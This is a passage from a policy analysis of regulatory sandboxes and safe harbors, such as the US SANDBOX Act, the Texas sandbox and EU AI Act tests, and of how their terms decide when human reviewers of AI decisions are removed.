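| A typical bad mistake | A collision with a pedestrian | A collision with a small plane | A broken program |
| Can someone undo it? | No | No | Usually, from a saved copy |

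The damage a mistake could do can explain much about when people require approval, apart from the law. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read and approve a command. If a bad command takes ten minutes to undo, approval saves time only when more than one command in 60 is bad. If a bad command could delete a customer database that would take 500 hours to rebuild, approval is worth the time even if only one command in 180,000 would do so. This assumes that the user always notices the mistake. A sensible programmer would therefore approve most edits automatically and keep prior approval for deletions. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it studied on its wider platform to be irreversible, so prior approval of every action mostly checked reversible ones.

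For a taxi company, a safety driver who costs $30 an hour is worth the money if they prevent one $300,000 crash every 10,000 hours. A company that looked only at those figures would remove its drivers as soon as preventable crashes became rarer than that. But 4,000 cars running 15 hours a day drive a total of 60,000 hours, so they could still have almost six such crashes daily, and no city would accept that for long. The company therefore has to keep its drivers until its system is far safer than the wage calculation requires, even in a state that requires no permit. This would explain why companies kept safety drivers for long periods in Arizona and Texas.

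Comparisons within each case are more reliable, because the harm a mistake can do stays about the same. Waymo's record suggests that permits made little difference to a company whose cars were not ready. The 2025 drone waivers suggest that easier permission can matter a great deal when the equipment already works and a rule is the main obstacle. Coding agents show that people can give up prior approval without any change in the law, though even experienced users still kept some of it in most sessions.

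A loan decision falls between these cases, because a wrong refusal is usually easier to undo than a bad loan. If banks behaved like programmers, they would drop prior approval for small refusals first and keep it for large loans, regardless of what regulators had or had not written.

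## How do the terms of a safe harbor set the pace at which people are removed?

In 2025, the FAA made drone waivers easier to get. Police and fire departments still needed one, but monthly approvals rose about eightfold.

The terms a regulator sets for a safe harbor could also determine whether and when a bank removes the officers who approve its lending agent's loans. The safe harbor might protect the bank only if an officer approves every loan, require that approval only until the agent has a clean record over 3,000 loans, or protect the bank from the first day even if no officer is involved.

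### Three sets of terms

Lawmakers have written terms like these for AI across many industries. The US Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, would let companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal rules. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) provides for a state sandbox. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk AI, such as credit-scoring software, on real people outside a sandbox.

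| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Texas sandbox | EU sandboxes | EU tests outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | No federal enforcement of the waived rules | No state enforcement of the waived laws | No fines under the AI Act if the company follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | Permission to test before sale |
| Human oversight as a condition | No | No | Not in the law; the authority and company agree on safeguards | Yes, by qualified people, and decisions must be reversible |
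| Longest term | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | 36 months, extendable for good cause | Depends on the project; extendable | 6 months, extendable by 6 |
| If the authority doesn't answer | The Director may proceed after 90 days, or 120 with an extension | The test can't start | A decision is due within three months, but missing the deadline has no stated consequence | Approved after 30 days, unless national law rules this out |
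| Private lawsuits | Consumers can still sue for actual damages | The chapter doesn't block them | The company stays liable | The company stays liable |
| Published results | Yearly report to Congress | Yearly report to the legislature | Yearly reports; a company's exit report only if it agrees | No public report required by Article 60 |

None of the three sandboxes requires a company to keep a human reviewer, though officials could add that condition to a particular company's agreement. If they don't, whether the reviewer stays depends on terms that don't mention people, such as the length of a waiver.

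The SANDBOX Act is unlikely to become law in its current form. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2750* (2025), shows no action since September 10, 2025, when the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, so Cruz, a Republican, will lose the power to schedule it. The new majority might accept a sandbox with tighter conditions as part of a larger AI law, but it has little reason to adopt this one unchanged.

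The Texas sandbox has been law since January 1, 2026. It is unclear whether any company has started a test. The state's technology department must report the number of participants to the legislature each year, so the figure should eventually become public.

The EU's AI regulatory sandboxes are late. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one running, with 12 high-risk systems, and 16 countries had announced no plans. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission published draft rules on how the sandboxes should work, and EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for EU institutions, commented on them in March 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted them yet.

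The new deadline leaves little time for testing. The rules for many high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). A company that applied on the day its national sandbox opened could wait three months for a decision, leaving one month for testing before those rules began.

### What makes a removal safe?

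Removing a reviewer is safe if the mistakes that only the reviewer would have caught are few and minor. Let e be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong and k the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches. Removing the reviewer then lets through an extra

e × k

mistakes per decision.

Suppose one bank's agent is wrong about 1 percent of loans, and its officers catch half the mistakes. Removing the officers would let through five more mistakes in every 1,000 loans. A second bank's agent is wrong about 2 percent of loans, but its hurried officers catch only one mistake in 20, so removing them would let through only one more mistake in every 1,000 loans. The second bank is the worse lender, and its regulator may want better software or slower reviews. But a regulator that looked only at the agents' accuracy would let the first bank drop its officers first, even though they currently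 protect more customers than the second bank's officers do.

The regulator can't work out k from accuracy figures alone, but it could have the company plant known mistakes, or have independent reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. None of the sandbox laws requires either method. Under the US Senate bill, companies would report how many consumers they served, along with risks, incidents and benefits. The Texas Legislature asks for performance metrics, updates on risks, and feedback from users every quarter. A company could comply with either set of requirements without disclosing how many decisions a person approved or changed.

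The reviewers should also be independent, unlike those in Utah's first test, who worked for Doctronic. A regulator could choose them, charge the company for their work, and pay them the same amount whatever they find.

### How much evidence, and from how many people?

Utah stops requiring prior approval after a set number of prescriptions have been reviewed, if the results are good. That number largely determines whether such a test can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

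Suppose a regulator wants an agent to make fewer than one serious error in 1,000 decisions. The table gives the chance that an agent would pass each of three possible tests, assuming reviewers notice every serious error and the errors are independent.

| True rate of serious errors | No errors in 250 cases | No errors in 3,000 cases | At most 5 errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 74% | Over 99% |
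| 1 in 2,000 | 88% | 22% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 5% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

An agent whose error rate is right at the permitted limit can easily pass the short test. Such an agent rarely passes the test with 3,000 cases, but most agents with half the permitted error rate fail it too, because a single error is enough to fail. Allowing a few errors over 10,000 cases would let more good systems pass while screening out almost as many bad ones. A regulator who demands a perfect record may therefore keep reviewers in place long after they have stopped being useful.

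A cap on users limits the harm a bad system can do, but it also limits the evidence about how well the system works. If a bank may use its agent for only 100 applications a month, a test that requires 3,000 cases takes 30 months, and one that requires 10,000 takes more than eight years. A twelve-month waiver would expire before the bank could pass either test, so the officers would stay, whether or not the regulator intended that.

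The cap is least useful while a person approves every decision, since that person can already stop mistakes from reaching customers. A regulator could allow thousands of applications a month at that stage to gather evidence quickly. It could then set a low cap once decisions no longer need prior approval, and raise it as the results come in. The US bill and the Texas statute describe tests on a "limited basis" but set no numerical cap.

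### How long should protection last?

The length of a waiver influences whether a company moves its reviewers to other work or dismisses them. Suppose a bank would save $4m a year by dismissing its loan officers, after the cost of extra errors, but would spend $6m hiring and training replacements when the waiver expires. Dismissing them would save money overall only if the waiver lasted more than 18 months.

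With a one-year waiver, the bank would lose $2m by dismissing them, so it would probably keep them and have them review loans afterward. With a two-year waiver, it would gain $2m, and with a ten-year waiver, $34m. The break-even point is 18 months.

The SANDBOX Act's first term of two years already runs past that point, and the bank could reasonably expect renewals. The Director of the White House office "shall grant" up to four, of two years each, unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach. The Director doesn't have to find that the product has worked well. By the tenth year the bank might have nobody left who had ever reviewed a loan, and it would have strong reason to lobby against ending the waiver.

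The bill also provides a way to make waivers permanent. Each year the Director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. The list could also include any rule that the Director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason". Congress could then vote under a fast procedure, with two hours of debate in the House and a House committee stage of no more than ten legislative days. The procedure does not require evidence on what happened when companies removed their reviewers. Companies would have to tell consumers that a product sold under a waiver was a "temporary demonstration", even though it might stay on sale for ten years.

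Ending a test early would be harder. Under the US Senate bill, the Director may revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement, and must first give the company at least 30 days to correct the problem. If a company followed its agreement and its product still hurt people, the Director would need some other power to stop the test, perhaps one written into the agreement. EU authorities may suspend a sandbox test if they find a serious risk that the company can't reduce. Nolla's agreement in Utah is stricter still, because after severe harm every prescription would again need prior approval.

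### When the agency doesn't answer

The SANDBOX Act stops just short of automatic approval. The Director passes an application to the agency in charge of the rule within 14 days. The agency then has 90 days to decide, and may ask for 30 more. If it sends no decision, the Director must presume that the agency doesn't object and "may proceed with the application", but could still decline to do so.

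Even then, no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency. An agency that ignored the application might also ignore the agreement, and the bill has no rule for that case. It lets companies go to court if the Director fails to provide an agreement, but has no similar provision for an agency head who won't sign.

The agency's silence could also leave the company subject to weaker conditions. The agreement has to include terms that reduce the risks listed in the agency's written decision, but without a decision there is no list. An agency worried about removing loan officers would normally use the decision to ask for a human reviewer, so if it stays silent, the public could lose that safeguard. The Director could presumably still require a reviewer, but wouldn't have to.

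Suppose an agency receives 40 applications and has enough staff to examine 25 in time. Under the US bill, the other 15 could go ahead unexamined. Refusing all 15 would be difficult, because the agency must explain each refusal, including how likely each risk is and why it couldn't approve part of the request. The company could appeal to the Director, who may approve the application over the agency's objection. In Texas, the 15 would wait, since a company needs approval from the technology department and from every agency that would normally regulate it. Article 58 gives EU authorities three months to decide on sandbox applications but sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

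Article 60 combines quick automatic approval with firm conditions. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test may begin in countries whose law allows tacit approval. But the people overseeing the test must have the right qualifications, training and authority, those affected must normally have given informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

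These conditions don't always require prior approval. An agent could refuse the bakery's loan on Monday if an officer could effectively undo the refusal on Tuesday. A $40,000 payment would be harder to reverse if the company that received it had since gone bankrupt, so a company testing such payments might have to keep an officer's approval first. The condition therefore tends to preserve prior approval where mistakes are permanent. Users of coding agents would also be wise to keep it there. Article 60a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, such as cars and aircraft, where many mistakes can't be undone.

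### Lawsuits and hidden results

None of these laws would create the kind of safe harbor Rogers warns about, in which a company escapes both the regulator's review and private lawsuits. The US Senate bill forbids waiving a consumer's existing right to sue for "actual damages or an equitable remedy". Actual damages compensate for a real loss. The bill doesn't expressly protect claims for punitive damages or for the fixed sums that some laws award, so a company could have to pay less when sued than it does now.

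The bill also covers agencies' rules but not the statutes behind them. A lender could ask for a waiver from a rule on how it must explain a refusal of credit, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still forbid discrimination. A waiver would give a company little reason to remove its reviewers if it kept them mainly for fear of lawsuits, so the bill would have the most effect on companies that worried mainly about the agency.

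Outsiders may not learn enough to judge the results. In the EU, the authority writes an exit report on each test, which the company can later use to help show that it complies with the law. The public sees that report only if both the company and the authority agree. A company with poor results has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably make sandbox tests look more successful than they were. The Texas department must keep sensitive business information confidential, but its yearly report must cover the systems' overall performance.

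The SANDBOX Act would require companies to report harm to the Director and the agency within 72 hours, but its definition of a "risk of economic damage" covers only "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Wrongly refusing the bakery's loan would probably not count. The 72 hours also run from the incident rather than its discovery, so the deadline would pass long before anyone found a mistake that takes two years to surface, such as a missed tumor.

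### The case for supervised tests

Supporters argue that a sandbox replaces guesswork with clear terms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* quotes the chip designer Arm as saying that the bill's waiver process "reduces uncertainty that slows innovation". The law firm Steptoe compares the bill to a government-wide program of enforcement discretion and expects it could help companies use AI in heavily regulated industries. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cruz said a sandbox "is not a free pass" because other laws still apply.

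The best argument for sandboxes is that they produce evidence. Within five months, Utah was able to publish how often physicians agreed with an AI system, while nobody has similar figures for US banks, which have no such program. Marcelin reports that Spain's authority published guidelines for other companies based on its experience with its first sandbox. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, welcomes a Commission proposal to coordinate sandboxes of all kinds as a way to simplify regulation from the bottom up. EU governments agreed on common principles on December 4, including procedures for stopping harmful tests and guidance on evaluating results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

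Whether a test can tell safe removal from unsafe removal depends on what the company has to measure. FedScoop reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, whose office would run the US program, cited commercial drones as a success for this approach. The drone waivers show that when permission is easier to get, observers can be removed quickly. They would be better evidence of safety if the FAA also required departments to report how often a drone came close to another aircraft, with and without observers. The SANDBOX Act has a similar gap, because a company could complete ten years of waivers without anyone estimating e × k.

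### The case against them

Some critics of sandboxes favor light regulation. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, a paper on fintech for the free-market Mercatus Center, Knight and Mitchell warn that a regulator may favor the companies it admits and that investors may mistake admission for quality. The earlier funding studies make the second concern plausible, since sandbox firms may have raised more money because admission reassured investors. Knight and Mitchell would keep sandboxes but recommend admitting as many qualified firms as possible, running short tests and publishing detailed findings.

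Their proposals would also produce better evidence about reviewers. A regulator that admits only the best-run banks learns how removal works only at those banks. The values of e and k could be very different at a small lender that uses the same software with poorer data. The SANDBOX Act partly addresses favoritism by letting the Director apply for a waiver that any company could then ask to use. But companies across an industry could then remove reviewers before any one of them had tested the change.

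Other critics worry that protection will gradually weaken. Marcelin notes that EU companies might choose the least strict national sandbox. Article 58 strengthens that incentive because participation in one country must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If one country let lenders drop prior approval after 250 loans and another required 10,000, most lenders would prefer the first. The Commission's delayed rules could prevent this by setting common minimum standards. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) objects more broadly that constant experimentation makes the AI Act less stable.

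These objections are strong reasons to change a sandbox's terms, but they don't show whether a particular reviewer is still needed. If a company keeps prior approval during the first stage of a test, customers lose little protection while the regulator finds out whether the reviewer is needed.

### Silence, or a permanent human reviewer

Regulators could also say nothing and let fear of penalties hold companies back. This requires nothing of the regulator and avoids endorsing a system that later fails. It may also work reasonably well where injured people can easily sue, because a company with a worse system expects to pay more.

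But when regulators are silent, what a company does depends mostly on how much risk it will accept. Robinhood opened accounts to customers' agents while Schwab blocked them, and nothing suggests that this was because the agents there made fewer mistakes. Where the law forbids an act unless someone allows it, silence stops good and bad systems alike and produces no record that could help anyone tell them apart later.

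Lawmakers could instead require human review permanently. This would protect people from a company that overestimates its system, and it may be the best choice for rare decisions with irreversible results, where nobody could gather 10,000 cases. But a law that only requires a person to approve each decision can't guarantee that the person reads it. If k is close to zero, or if the AI improves until e is close to zero, companies would have to keep paying for reviewers who catch few errors.

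A permanent requirement would be more useful if companies had to record each time a reviewer overruled the AI, and independent experts checked who was right. The reviewer would then protect customers and produce the evidence for deciding whether to change the law. This would be much like the first stage of a sandbox, except that the company would have no promise of a second stage.

### Setting the terms to slow, stage or speed removal

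A regulator could choose from terms like these, depending on what it wanted to happen to human reviewers.

| Term | To slow removal | To stage it | To speed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Required throughout | Required until the system passes a test | Not required |
| Evidence | No route out of prior approval | An error limit set in advance, checked by independent reviewers | The company's own performance reports |
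| Users | A low cap | Many during prior approval, few just after it ends, then more | No cap |
| Length | Under a year | Long enough to collect the evidence | Ten years, with renewal as the norm |
| Results | Published in full | Published in full at each stage | Confidential |
| Private lawsuits | Allowed | Allowed, with insurance required | Blocked |
| No answer from the agency | Counts as refusal | Counts as refusal to move to the next stage | Counts as approval |
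| Serious harm | Ends the protection | Brings back prior approval at once | Gives the company time to correct the problem |

The terms in the staged column require the most from the regulator, which needs enough staff to check results and answer on time. They also require the company to keep some reviewers available, as Nolla must in Utah.

The terms in the slow column work only where companies need permission, as they do for prescribing. A bank that doesn't need permission can ignore a safe harbor it finds too demanding.

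In the earlier worked example, meeting the safe harbor's conditions cost a bank $0.8m a year, and every bank that put the chance of a $20m penalty above 4 percent used it. If stricter conditions raised that cost to $3m, banks that put the chance between 4 and 15 percent would no longer use it. They would still issue loans without an officer's prior approval, but would stop the sampled review they had done to qualify for the cheaper safe harbor. Banks that put the chance above 20 percent would still use the safe harbor to end prior approval, because $3m plus $1m of errors is less than the $5m their officers cost. The regulator would have to write a binding rule to keep officers approving loans at all of these banks.
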